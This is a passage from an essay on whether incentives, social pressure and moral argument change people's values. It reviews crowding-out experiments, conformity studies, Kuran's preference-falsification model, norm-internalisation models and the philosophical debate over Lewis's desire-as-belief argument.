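The review cites 15 of the 50 studies as examples of crowding in. Two experiments that Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran in rural Colombia, one with colleagues, show how similar fines can have opposite effects. Villagers played a game about taking from a shared resource, such as a forest. In the first experiment, a fine for taking too much made them more selfish and did not prevent overuse for long. In the second, Cárdenas also announced how much each person should take for the good of the group. Without a fine, villagers took 44% less than purely selfish players would have. With the announcement and a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players facing that fine would have. A larger fine made almost no further difference, so the villagers seem to have treated the fine as a reminder of their duty rather than as a cost. But the announcement alone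 might have had the same effect.

A penalty's effect can also depend on who chooses it. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, a mild penalty for failing to contribute had no clear effect when the experimenters imposed it, but raised contributions when the group voted for it. The vote may have strengthened the players' sense of duty. They also learned from it that others intended to contribute, which could have been enough by itself to raise contributions.

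In a striking case outside the laboratory, plastic bag use in Ireland fell by 94% within two weeks after the country introduced a tax on bags in 2002. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast this tax with the Haifa centres' fine for late parents. A publicity campaign had explained the purpose of the tax, whereas the centres gave parents no moral reason for the fine. Shoppers also chose deliberately and in public whether to take a bag, while parents could be late through no fault of their own. But the tax was still in force when bag use fell, so the fall does not show that shoppers would have kept refusing bags if the tax had been removed.

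### Payments for vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test how payments affect a decision with serious consequences. For *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues offered a random group of Swedish adults 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first vaccine dose within 30 days. In the comparison group, 71.6% got one in that time. The offer raised this share by 4.2 percentage points.

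The payment could have increased vaccination and still weakened people's sense of duty. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, therefore followed the same people for up to a year. Health records showed that those offered the payment were no less likely to get a second, unpaid dose. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than about half a percentage point. In a survey, their sense of moral obligation to be vaccinated was almost identical to the comparison group's, differing by 0.001 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.084 to 0.086). They also trusted vaccine providers no less and were no more likely to feel forced.

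Schneider and colleagues provide better evidence about lasting motivation than the Haifa study, because they measured moral attitudes directly as well as later unpaid behaviour. But they studied a single modest payment in a rich country, and few participants were strongly opposed to vaccination. A vaccine also protects the person who takes it, so moral motives may matter less for vaccination than for giving blood.

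Payments did not always work elsewhere. *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Chang, Jacobson and colleagues, 2021) tested payments of $10 or $50 for unvaccinated members of a health plan under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither payment raised vaccination overall, and payments reduced it in some subgroups. Payments may have made some hesitant people more suspicious, but when researchers examine many subgroups, a few are likely to show a fall by chance.

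In rural Ghana, 36.6% of people in villages offered cash for vaccination had a confirmed vaccination, compared with 30.3% in villages without the offer, according to *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting*. The smaller of two payments had the larger effect. The larger payment may have made the vaccine seem risky, though the trial does not establish this. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* reviewed many such studies and found little evidence that incentive programmes undermine vaccination.

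### From experiments to policy

In *The Devil is in the Details*, the economist Rachel Kranton (2017) reviews Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, which argues that governments should combine incentives with moral appeals. She accepts that incentives often have surprising effects, both in the laboratory and outside it, but complains that researchers have seldom tested why. Haifa parents may have learned from the fine that lateness did little harm, and Irish shoppers may have learned from the tax that plastic bags did a lot. If so, both groups would have changed their behaviour even if their values had stayed the same. Kranton wants researchers to measure beliefs and attitudes directly, as Schneider and colleagues later did.

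This matters because policymakers need to predict what a new incentive will do, not explain what an old one did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes defend laboratory findings by showing that people who cooperate in experiments also tend to cooperate in ordinary life. For example, Brazilian shrimpers who were more patient and cooperative in games cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape and preserved the stock for everyone. This is good evidence that the games measure real traits, but it does not show that a fine that crowds out cooperation in a game would do the same at a fishery.

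Kranton also argues that the effect of an incentive depends on local customs. Bowles had suggested a better notice for the Haifa centres, in which a council of parents would thank punctual families, offer them an award, and announce the names of late parents at the annual party. Kranton points out that the centres may have no such council or party, and that Israeli parents might find the public shaming offensive. The proposal also raises the fine from 10 shekels to 1,000, so if lateness fell, the larger fine alone might explain it.

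An experiment by Iris Bohnet and colleagues supports her point about local customs. They let some investors punish trustees who betrayed them. With this option, more Saudi investors were willing to trust their partner, but fewer Americans were.

### Markets and civic virtue

The modern debate began with Richard Titmuss, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1971) that paying for blood encourages a "market mentality" and makes people less willing to help strangers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow were unconvinced, and at the time there was little evidence either way. The philosopher Michael Sandel has since made a similar argument about many other goods. Bowles shares part of this worry. David Hume advised lawmakers to design institutions as if everyone were a knave, and Bowles replies that people governed this way may start to behave like knaves.

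But Bowles argues that the rule of law can support civic values by protecting people who act on them, so he does not conclude that liberal societies, with their markets and impersonal laws, must use up their citizens' virtue. Many people want to cooperate but do not want others to take advantage of them. In an experiment at Hokkaido University in Japan, students contributed more to a common fund when they knew that other players would be punished for not contributing, even though they faced no punishment themselves.

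International evidence supports the same conclusion. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues had 16 groups of students around the world play a similar game in which players could pay to punish each other. Where the rule of law was weak, players more often punished generous contributors, which discouraged them from contributing again. These countries differ in many other ways, so weak rule of law may not be the cause. The Hokkaido experiment is stronger evidence, but it shows only that protection helps people act on values they already have.

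Whether such protection also helps people acquire civic values may depend on what it leads them to infer about each other. In Hokkaido, the students faced no penalty themselves, so anyone who saw them contribute could tell that they wanted to. An ordinary legal system threatens everyone with punishment, so honest people may seem to be acting only to avoid it. In Hwang and Bowles's model, that would make honesty seem rarer than it is, and the next generation would be less likely to copy it.

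## Social pressure: outward compliance and private change

Suppose a woman takes a job in an office where nobody eats meat, and within a month she is ordering vegetarian lunches too. She may only want to avoid her colleagues' remarks. That would be compliance, a change in behaviour without a change in private preferences. She may instead have inferred that her colleagues know something about meat and health, in which case her beliefs have changed. Or she may have come to care about animals, and so have internalised a value.

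Her later behaviour can show which explanation is right. If she was complying, she will order steak when she eats alone. If she was relying on her colleagues' knowledge, she will go back to meat when she discovers that they know nothing special about health. If she has internalised the value, she will avoid meat in both cases and after she leaves the job.

### What people say in front of a group

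In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. In those rounds, the real participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern (*The power of social influence*, 2023) and found an error rate of 33%. Paying students a Swiss franc for each correct answer lowered it to 25%.

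Franzen and Mader also had the groups answer five political questions aloud. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. But nobody asked the students again in private, so they may have gone along without changing their minds. The questions were also fairly mild, and the students may not have thought much about them before. They might have resisted more on a subject closer to their identity.

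When Asch let some participants answer privately, the error rate fell from 43% to 12.5%, compared with 1% among people who faced no group. Most of the effect was therefore compliance, but a few people seem to have doubted what they saw.

Asch compared people who answered in public with different people who answered in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) compared the same people in both conditions. In the study, 21 women judged the shade of a square on a scale from 1 to 99 after hearing three confederates give answers that were sometimes about 15 points off. These wrong answers shifted the women's judgments by 4.3 points when they spoke aloud and by 1.5 points when they typed their answers privately. About a third of the public effect remained in private, though the sample is too small to estimate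 that fraction precisely. The private change was also only in a belief about a colour, not in what the women valued.

### Why people accept influence

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman thought the contrast between public conformity and private acceptance was incomplete, because some religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" really do change their beliefs but keep the new ones only with constant support from a group. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, calls this identification, which means accepting a view in order to keep a relationship or role that is part of how one sees oneself. He uses "internalisation" for accepting a view because it fits values one already holds, and he expects such views to persist without outside support.

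Kelman tested the distinction in an experiment published in 1958. He played each of a group of Black first-year college students one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over the listeners, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then completed three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers to one, another only reminded them of the speaker, and the last involved neither scrutiny by the speaker nor a reminder.

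Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new view only when he would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it only when they had him in mind. Those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it on all three questionnaires.

This is good evidence that the source of a person's influence affects where the change shows up. But a listener who trusts an expert may only have acquired a new belief about a policy's effects, and beliefs also persist when nobody is watching. To find out whether the listener's values had changed, Kelman would have had to discredit the expert afterwards and see whether the new view survived.

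### An influence that lasted three days

Another way to look for private change is to ask people again later. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, asked Chinese students to rate how attractive they found women's faces, and then to rate the same faces again up to three months later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the study used 280 photographs and an eight-point scale. After rating each face, students saw what they believed was the average rating from 200 other students. This average matched their own rating a quarter of the time, and was otherwise one to three points higher or lower.

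Different students returned after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Ratings had moved towards the group's after one and three days, but there was no sign of influence after seven days or three months.

Huang and colleagues interpret this as a short-lived change in private opinion. Students who only wanted to be seen to agree would have had little reason to keep agreeing days later, when they could no longer see the group's ratings. This is plausible, but the students returned to the same laboratory, and some may have remembered the group's rating and thought it was the right answer. A weaker effect may also have remained after a week without being detected.

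Three days is unlikely to be a general limit. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people changed their political attitudes after meeting a group that unanimously disagreed with them, and the change lasted. People's own choices can also affect their ratings for much longer. In the study of holiday destinations, the effect was still there three years later.

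A test on moral values would need several things that the study of faces did not. To find out whether group opinion can make people care more about refugees, researchers could first measure in private how much of their own money participants would give to a refugee charity, then tell a random half that most of their peers thought helping refugees was a duty. Months later, an apparently unconnected organisation could ask all the participants to give to a different refugee cause. The size of their gifts would measure how committed they were, and the new setting would make them less likely to give just to please the original researchers.

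The researchers would also need to tell a new value apart from trust in the group's judgment. Before the second appeal, they could tell some participants that the peer opinion had been made up. If those participants then gave no more than people who had never heard the opinion, they had probably been relying on what they thought others knew. If they still gave more, the value had probably become their own.

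### Copying a choice or valuing it more

Models of learning offer a more exact way to ask what happens when one person copies another. In these models, a learner gives each option a number *Q*, which is an estimate of how rewarding it will be. After choosing option *c* and receiving a reward *r*, the learner updates the estimate:

*Q*(*c*) ← *Q*(*c*) + α_p[*r* − *Q*(*c*)].

The arrow means "becomes", and α_p is how quickly the learner responds to their own results. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared ways of adding other people's choices to this model. In what they call decision biasing, seeing someone choose option *d* makes the learner more likely to choose it next time but leaves *Q* alone. If π(*d*) is the probability of choosing *d*, then

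π(*d*) ← π(*d*) + α_i[1 − π(*d*)].

In value shaping, the learner treats the other person's choice as if it were a reward of 1:

*Q*(*d*) ← *Q*(*d*) + α_i[1 − *Q*(*d*)].

In both rules, α_i is the strength of imitation. Suppose it is 0.2 and a learner values options A and B at 0, so she chooses each half the time. She then sees someone choose A. Under decision biasing, her probability of choosing A rises to 0.6 for her next choice and then returns to 0.5. Under value shaping, *Q*(A) rises to 0.2. If her probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−2[*Q*(A) − *Q*(B)])), this also raises the probability to about 0.6, but it stays there until her own wins and losses change her estimates. If she sees a second person choose A, *Q*(A) rises to 0.36.

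Najar and colleagues had 24 people in one experiment and 44 in another choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. One symbol in each pair won points more often. Between their own choices, participants saw what they believed were another participant's choices, but not whether those choices won. A computer generated these choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled partner and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

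With a skilled partner, value shaping was the best model for an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. Decision biasing could not explain why a partner's choice still affected people two choices later. With an unskilled partner, the best model left out the partner's choices. Value shaping was also the best model for data from a third experiment with 302 people. In all three experiments, people gave more weight to their own results than to their partner's choices.

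*Q* is an estimate of how many points a symbol will bring, and participants wanted points throughout. The experimenters had told them that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so a skilled partner's choice was good evidence about which one to pick. In the model of the villager who stopped sharing, a change in *Q* through value shaping would be a change in *p*, his belief about whether neighbours return favours, not in *v*, how much he cares about them. Najar and colleagues suggest that in value shaping people may adopt others' preferences as their own, but acknowledge that in such a simple task they could not tell a change in the estimate from a change in the reward itself.

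An experiment in *Cultural Incentive Learning* comes closer to showing a new want. Children aged three to five did no better at a task when they received a plastic disc for correct answers. After watching other children receive the disc, they did better when they could earn it themselves. They may have come to want the disc for its own sake, though they could also have guessed it was useful for something.

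### How public opinion can change when private opinion does not

If people can agree in public without agreeing in private, a whole society can appear to hold a view that few of its members hold. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the concept to explain why revolutions take people by surprise.

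In his model, a person's private position *x* lies between 0, complete support for the government, and 1, complete support for the opposition. She chooses a public position *y* to maximise

*V*(*y*|*x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y*|*x*).

*R* is the effect of her public position on her reputation, including any rewards and punishments, and *N* is her satisfaction from being true to herself, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*. One person's support is too small to change the outcome, so her view of the best government affects her choice only through *N*.

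Suppose that supporting either side brings her a reputational benefit equal to the share of people who publicly support that side, and that *N* is 1 minus the distance between *y* and *x*. If a share *S* of people openly oppose the government, opposing it is worth *S* + *x* to her, and supporting it is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She will speak out once *S* reaches her threshold, 1 − *x*. A penalty for speaking out raises this threshold by half the penalty.

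Suppose ten people have private positions of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. Ana, at 1, is the government's strongest opponent, but she has a government job and would suffer a penalty of 0.2 for saying so. Her threshold is therefore 0.1, or one person in ten. Ben, at 0.9, has the same threshold without any penalty. The other eight need to see between two and nine open opponents. Nobody speaks, because each of the ten needs at least one other person to speak first.

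Then Ana retires, and the government can no longer fire her. Her threshold falls to zero and she speaks out. Ben joins her, then the person whose threshold is two, and so on until all ten openly oppose the government.

| Situation | Open opponents each person needs to see | Who speaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has her job | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | nobody |
| Ana retires | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | all ten |
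| Ana retires, but Ben is more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Ana only |
| Ana has her job, and the other eight come to agree with Ben | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | nobody |

Public opinion has gone from unanimous support to unanimous opposition, although no one's private position has moved. The government's private opponents were hiding their views before Ana retired, and now its four private supporters, whose positions run from 0.1 to 0.4, are hiding theirs. In the last row, private opinion instead turns sharply against the government, but nobody can see it.

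The third row differs from the second by one unit in one person's threshold, yet the protest never spreads. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown that, in collective behaviour generally, groups with similar average preferences can behave very differently.

Expectations alone can also lead people to speak out. If Ana still had her job but a false rumour spread that someone had spoken out, she and Ben would both speak out, and the others would follow.

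Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards, observers could find many causes, such as corruption and the brutality of the secret police.

The theory explains well why experts failed to see the revolution coming, since nobody can observe thresholds in advance. This also makes the theory hard to test, because after any revolution one can find a set of thresholds that would have produced it. Some Iranians may also have changed their minds in private as they heard the opposition's case. Asking them later would not settle this, because by then former supporters of the Shah had reason to hide their views. Kuran takes private preferences as given, but long silence may change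 them too, since people who never hear an objection are less likely to think of it.

### Saudi husbands who misjudged their neighbours

Preference falsification is easier to study when researchers can measure private opinion directly. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) anonymously surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh about whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. The men took part in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew about half of the others in his group. When the researchers paid them for accurate guesses of how many others in their group had said yes, about three quarters guessed too low.

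The researchers then told half of the men how many in their group had really agreed. At the end, each man chose between taking a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The information raised the share who chose the service from 23% to 32%. Three to five months later, it had also raised the share of wives who had applied for a job outside the home from 6% to 16%, and the share who had been to an interview from 1% to 6%. The number of wives who had a job did not clearly increase.

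The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and let some of them report only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. The researchers estimated support for women working at 80% using this method, compared with 82% when they asked directly.

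Most of these husbands probably acted differently because they had learned what other men thought. The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they cannot rule out that the information persuaded some who had been opposed. But it had about the same effect on men who had supported women working from the start, so persuasion cannot be the main explanation.

Unlike Kuran's citizens, these men were not necessarily hiding their views out of fear. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who discussed it frequently judged other men's opinions much more accurately. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the misjudgment but found a markedly different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family. A man can think women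 should be free to work and still believe their families suffer when they do.

### How a norm becomes a person's own

A norm can last without anyone internalising it, as long as people keep rewarding those who follow it and punishing those who break it. Some theorists have therefore asked why people internalise norms at all, since someone who obeys only when others are watching would seem to do better.

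Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson modelled how the capacity to internalise norms could have evolved. In models of this kind, people care about following the norm as well as about their material payoff, but only the payoff affects how many descendants they have. Suppose joining a group hunt reduces a man's payoff by 3 and brings him 1 in extra meat, a net loss of 2. If he cared only about his payoff, he would stay at home. But suppose a fully internalised norm would add 5 to the value he places on joining. If his capacity to internalise norms is η, a number between 0 and 1, the norm adds 5η, and he joins when 5η is greater than 2, which means η is above 0.4.

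A man who hunts or fights for his group because he has internalized a norm does worse than a neighbour who shares the meat and stays at home. But a group with many such men may catch more food or defeat its rivals, and this can outweigh the individual loss. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports that models of this process suggest the capacity to internalize norms evolves under a wide range of conditions when groups must cooperate against environmental challenges or neighbouring groups. The models assume that people can already learn norms through reward and punishment.

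To predict what pressure does within one lifetime, a model also needs to show how attitudes change. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, combines people's actions, their attitudes and their beliefs about each other. The review *Modelling social norms* gives his equation for a person's own attitude *y*:

*y*′ = *y* + α(*x* − *y*) + β(*X* − *y*) + γ(*G* − *y*).

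Here *y*′ is the attitude in the next round, *x* is what the person did, *X* is what their peers did on average, and *G* is what an authority, such as a church or government, wants people to do. The weights α, β and γ measure how strongly *x*, *X* and *G* affect the attitude. The α term represents cognitive dissonance, since it brings people's attitudes into line with their actions.

Suppose villagers think they should each give 2 units to a common fund, and an authority forces them all to give 8. Let α be 0.1, and let β and γ each be 0.05. All three pulls are towards 8, so after one round the villagers think they should give 3.2, and after ten rounds about 7.4.

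If the authority then leaves and giving costs the villagers nothing, they will give what they now think is right, and their attitudes will stay at 7.4. But if giving is costly, they may give only half of what they think is right. Their own conduct and their neighbours' will then lower the amount they think they should give, which in this example halves about every nine rounds. Gavrilets similarly predicts that a group's long-run average depends largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values the authority promotes.

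The equation treats an action the same way whatever caused it, which may be a mistake. In his doctoral research, Kelman had schoolchildren listen to a talk that contradicted their opinions about comic books and then write essays giving their own views. Children whom he strongly encouraged to support the speaker, with a guaranteed reward, were more likely to do so in their essays, but their opinions changed less than those of children who had more freedom. In the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, however, students' attitudes changed by the same amount whether or not they felt free to refuse. It is therefore uncertain whether stronger pressure makes people less likely to adopt a value.

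A single disagreement with strangers probably won't give someone a lasting new value. We should expect a value to last when the pressure has gone on for years, the person's friends still behave the same way after it ends, and acting on the value takes little sacrifice. If Kelman is right, the value must also connect with something the person already cares about. A boy whose school punishes lying may stay honest as an adult if he comes to see lying as unfair to his friends, but he may start lying as soon as he leaves if he only learned to fear the headmaster.

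## Can evidence about what is good change what an agent wants?

A boy might give up lying because it is unfair to his friends. He may always have wanted to be fair and only learned that lying is unfair, so that he found a new means to something he already wanted. Or perhaps an argument convinced him that fairness is good, and he started to want it for that reason. He would then have a new final value, meaning something he wants for its own sake. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether evidence or argument can give someone a new final value.

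### Hume and his opponents

David Hume thought that beliefs and desires are separate states of mind. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) describes his view as the claim that no belief rationally requires any desire. Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to the scratching of his finger. He thought a desire could be criticized as unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. A thirsty man who thinks a glass of petrol is water will stop wanting to drink it once he smells it, but his thirst was not a mistake. On the Humean view, evidence changes people's beliefs and the wants they derive from those beliefs, but not what they want for its own sake.

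In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) defends Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move us to act. He considers an apparent counterexample in which a philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane, against everything you feel, because you believe it would be good if he got the job. Your belief about what is good seems to have moved you by itself. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you did want to hire the best candidate, though you felt no enthusiasm for it.

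The reply is plausible here, but a Humean can suppose a cold desire behind any action, much as Stigler and Becker could always suppose an unobserved change in skill. Some people go further and define a person's real final values as the ones she would never want to change, so that any value that does change must have been instrumental. If her views about how to organise society shift over the years, they would say that a deeper, constant value must have guided the shift. This saves the Humean claim but makes it nearly empty, since nobody can identify the deeper value except by saying that something must have stayed the same. A person can also lose a value she wanted to keep, as when a father who wanted always to love his children stops loving them.

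Hume's opponents think that believing something is good can itself produce a desire for it. Such a belief doesn't always produce the desire, since plenty of people believe that exercise would be good for them and have no wish to do any. More careful opponents claim only that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what is good. Lewis tried to show that even this is impossible.

### Lewis's argument

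Lewis worked within Bayesian decision theory, which represents a person's beliefs by probabilities and her desires by numbers. Let *A* be any proposition, such as "the department hires Meane", and let *A*\* be the proposition that *A* is good. *P* is the person's degree of belief, and *V* is her degree of desire, on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim that Lewis called "desire as belief" is that, for any *A*,

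*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*\*).

Someone who is 60% sure that hiring Meane would be good therefore wants it to degree 0.6.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the simplest version of the argument. It needs one more premise, which they call invariance: learning that *A* is true should not change how much a person desires *A*. After she learns *A*, her belief that *A* is good becomes *P*(*A*\*|*A*), the probability of *A*\* given *A*. If her desire always equals that belief, and her desire must not move, then

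*P*(*A*\*|*A*) = *P*(*A*\*).

In other words, the news that the department has hired Meane can tell her nothing about whether hiring him is good.

Her beliefs might satisfy this equation at first, but ordinary learning can make them stop satisfying it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the department will hire Meane and, independently, a 60% chance that hiring him would be good. A well-informed colleague then tells her that either the department is hiring Meane or it is passing up a good appointment. She rules out the possibility that the department won't hire him and that hiring him would not be good, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities so that they add up to 1, as Bayes's rule requires.

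| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired, and this is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Meane hired, and this is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Meane not hired, though it would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Meane not hired, and it would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |
| Probability that hiring Meane is good | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The same, given that the department hires him | 0.60 | 0.60 |

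Suppose an agent wants Meane hired to degree 0.75 and believes to the same degree that hiring him would be good. If she learned that he had got the job, Bayes's rule would lower that belief to 0.6, and her desire would have to fall with it if desires match beliefs about the good, a view called desire as belief. But under invariance, learning that he was hired should not change how much she wants it. She therefore cannot keep desire as belief, invariance and Bayes's rule together. Lewis kept the last two and concluded that desires do not match beliefs about the good.

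### Replies to Lewis

The weakest of the three is invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is usually read as how welcome the news of it would be. On that reading, *V* depends on how much a person already expects the news. Suppose that surviving an operation is 100 units better for a patient than dying, and that no news counts as zero. If he has an even chance, the news that he will survive is worth +50 and the news that he will die −50. If he is 99% sure of surviving, the figures are +1 and −99. The gap is 100 in both cases, so he still prefers life to death by the same amount, and only the zero point has moved. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) uses this feature of Jeffrey's theory to show that invariance contradicts the framework Lewis assumed.

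In his defence, Lewis argued that a completely specified possible world includes the truth about what is good in it, so anyone evaluating that world goes by that truth. A world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly therefore counts as good by its own standard, however unlikely we think that world is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that this requires worlds to contain claims about their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

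Bradley and List avoid the problem by dividing each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part. If a person's probability for a world is always the product of her probabilities for the two parts, then learning a pure fact never changes her beliefs about pure values. Desire as belief and invariance can then both hold for purely factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter. The colleague's remark about Meane caused the problem because it mixed fact and value.

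They also argue that invariance is implausible when fact and value are connected in someone's mind. A decathlete who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump may hope that jumping counts for more in what makes a great athlete. If she learned that she was about to run a superb 100 metres, she might instead hope that sprinting counts for more.

Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's conclusion in another way, by rejecting his assumption that *A*\* is the same proposition whatever the person believes. If what counts as good for her depends partly on her state of mind, *A*\* can change as her beliefs do, and his proof no longer works. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability, and it need have nothing to do with objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several well-established theories of what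 is right already make it depend on the agent in this way. A drawback of their reply is that it makes evidence about what is good partly evidence about the person herself.

Other critics have looked for different faults in Lewis's proof. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that Hume's opponents could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, or say that the proof concerns only impossibly idealised people. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, claims that one of the proof's essential assumptions is provably false.

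Still, Lewis was right to reject his equation, even if his argument against it fails. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off your boat. You are 95% sure that saving Ann would be good and equally sure about Bob, so by the equation you want to save each to degree 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but that would require a probability of 1.9, which is impossible. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* uses this example to show that goodness must come in more than two degrees, and argues that the causal version of the equation fails for the same reason.

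Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better equation. A rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *g* × *P*(*A* is good to degree *g*).

The symbol Σ means that we add the terms for every possible degree *g*. If saving a friend is good to degree 10 with probability 0.95 and to degree 0 otherwise, you desire it to degree 9.5, and you desire saving both to degree 19. This formula is consistent with decision theory and allows evidence about what is good to change what a rational person wants.

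However, Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept his equation, so it can't settle their dispute. A Humean can say that a rational person wants to do whatever is good, and that this standing desire turns her beliefs about goodness into more specific wants. The Humean's opponent says that the beliefs are enough. They disagree about someone who has no standing desire to do good and then becomes convinced that cruelty to animals is bad. The Humean expects this belief not to change what he wants, and no theorem about probabilities can settle whether that is right.

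### When different features start to matter

Preferences can change without a change of belief. Someone who has had gallstones may switch from rich food to healthy food, although he always knew which was which. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, explain such cases by supposing that only some properties of the options, the set *M*, motivate a person at a given time. She prefers option *x* to option *y* if she ranks the properties in *M* that *x* has above those that *y* has. *M* may change between situations, while her ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation, stays fixed.

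Their example is a choice of cakes. A woman ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither.

| What motivates her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy, then plain and healthy, then sweet and unhealthy, then plain and unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | both sweet cakes above both plain ones |
| Health only | both healthy cakes above both unhealthy ones |
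| Neither | no preference |

An agent motivated only by sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. If health begins to motivate her too, she comes to prefer the plain cake, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

Dietrich and List show that preferences fit this pattern if they meet two conditions, as long as the range of possible motivational states is wide enough. A person must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And when a new property begins to motivate her, it must not affect her choice between two options that both lack it. Limiting how *M* can vary would give the model predictions that experimenters could test, which addresses the worry that such a freely varying *M* could explain anything. For example, if people can attend to at most three properties at once, each of which an option either has or lacks, they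 can sort options into at most eight levels of preference at a time.

Dietrich and List argue that not every such change can be redescribed as learning. Their example is an alcoholic who refuses to enter a bar because he knows that, once inside, he would give in to the attraction of wine. If only new information could change his preferences, he would have no reason to guard against his later self, who would want the same things and know at least as much. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), they had argued that experiences and psychological changes can alter preferences without conveying information.

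Moral argument has a limited role in the model. An argument against factory farming may make a shopper notice the suffering behind a cheap chicken, and if her weighing relation already counts suffering heavily against a product, she will change what she buys. A photograph might do the same without giving any reason. But if she has always noticed the suffering and thought it unimportant, an argument that it matters would have to change how she weighs it against price, and the model doesn't explain how it could. A Humean could accept all of this, because the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, and Dietrich and List use this deeper, unchanging preference to explain changes in what people choose.

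A moral argument could claim that a person ignores a property that ought to motivate her, or that she gives it the wrong weight. A strict egoist, for instance, attends only to properties that affect himself. Hume would have denied that such criticism is a matter of reason. Immanuel Kant would have disagreed, because he thought that reason judges people's ends as well as their means.

### What else has to change

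*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, by the philosopher Richard Bradley (2008), compares three models. In the most restrictive, only new information can alter what a person prefers. A more flexible model also allows her prior beliefs to change. The most general, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, allows her fundamental desires to change as well. For example, a man may turn down a bowl of soup because he has learned that it contains mushrooms, because he now thinks soup is more likely to contain them, or because he no longer likes them.

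When only desires change and beliefs stay the same, the general model reduces to an equation that Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives as

*v*\*(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σ [*v*\*(*Aᵢ*) − *v*(*Aᵢ*)] × *p*(*Aᵢ*|*X*).

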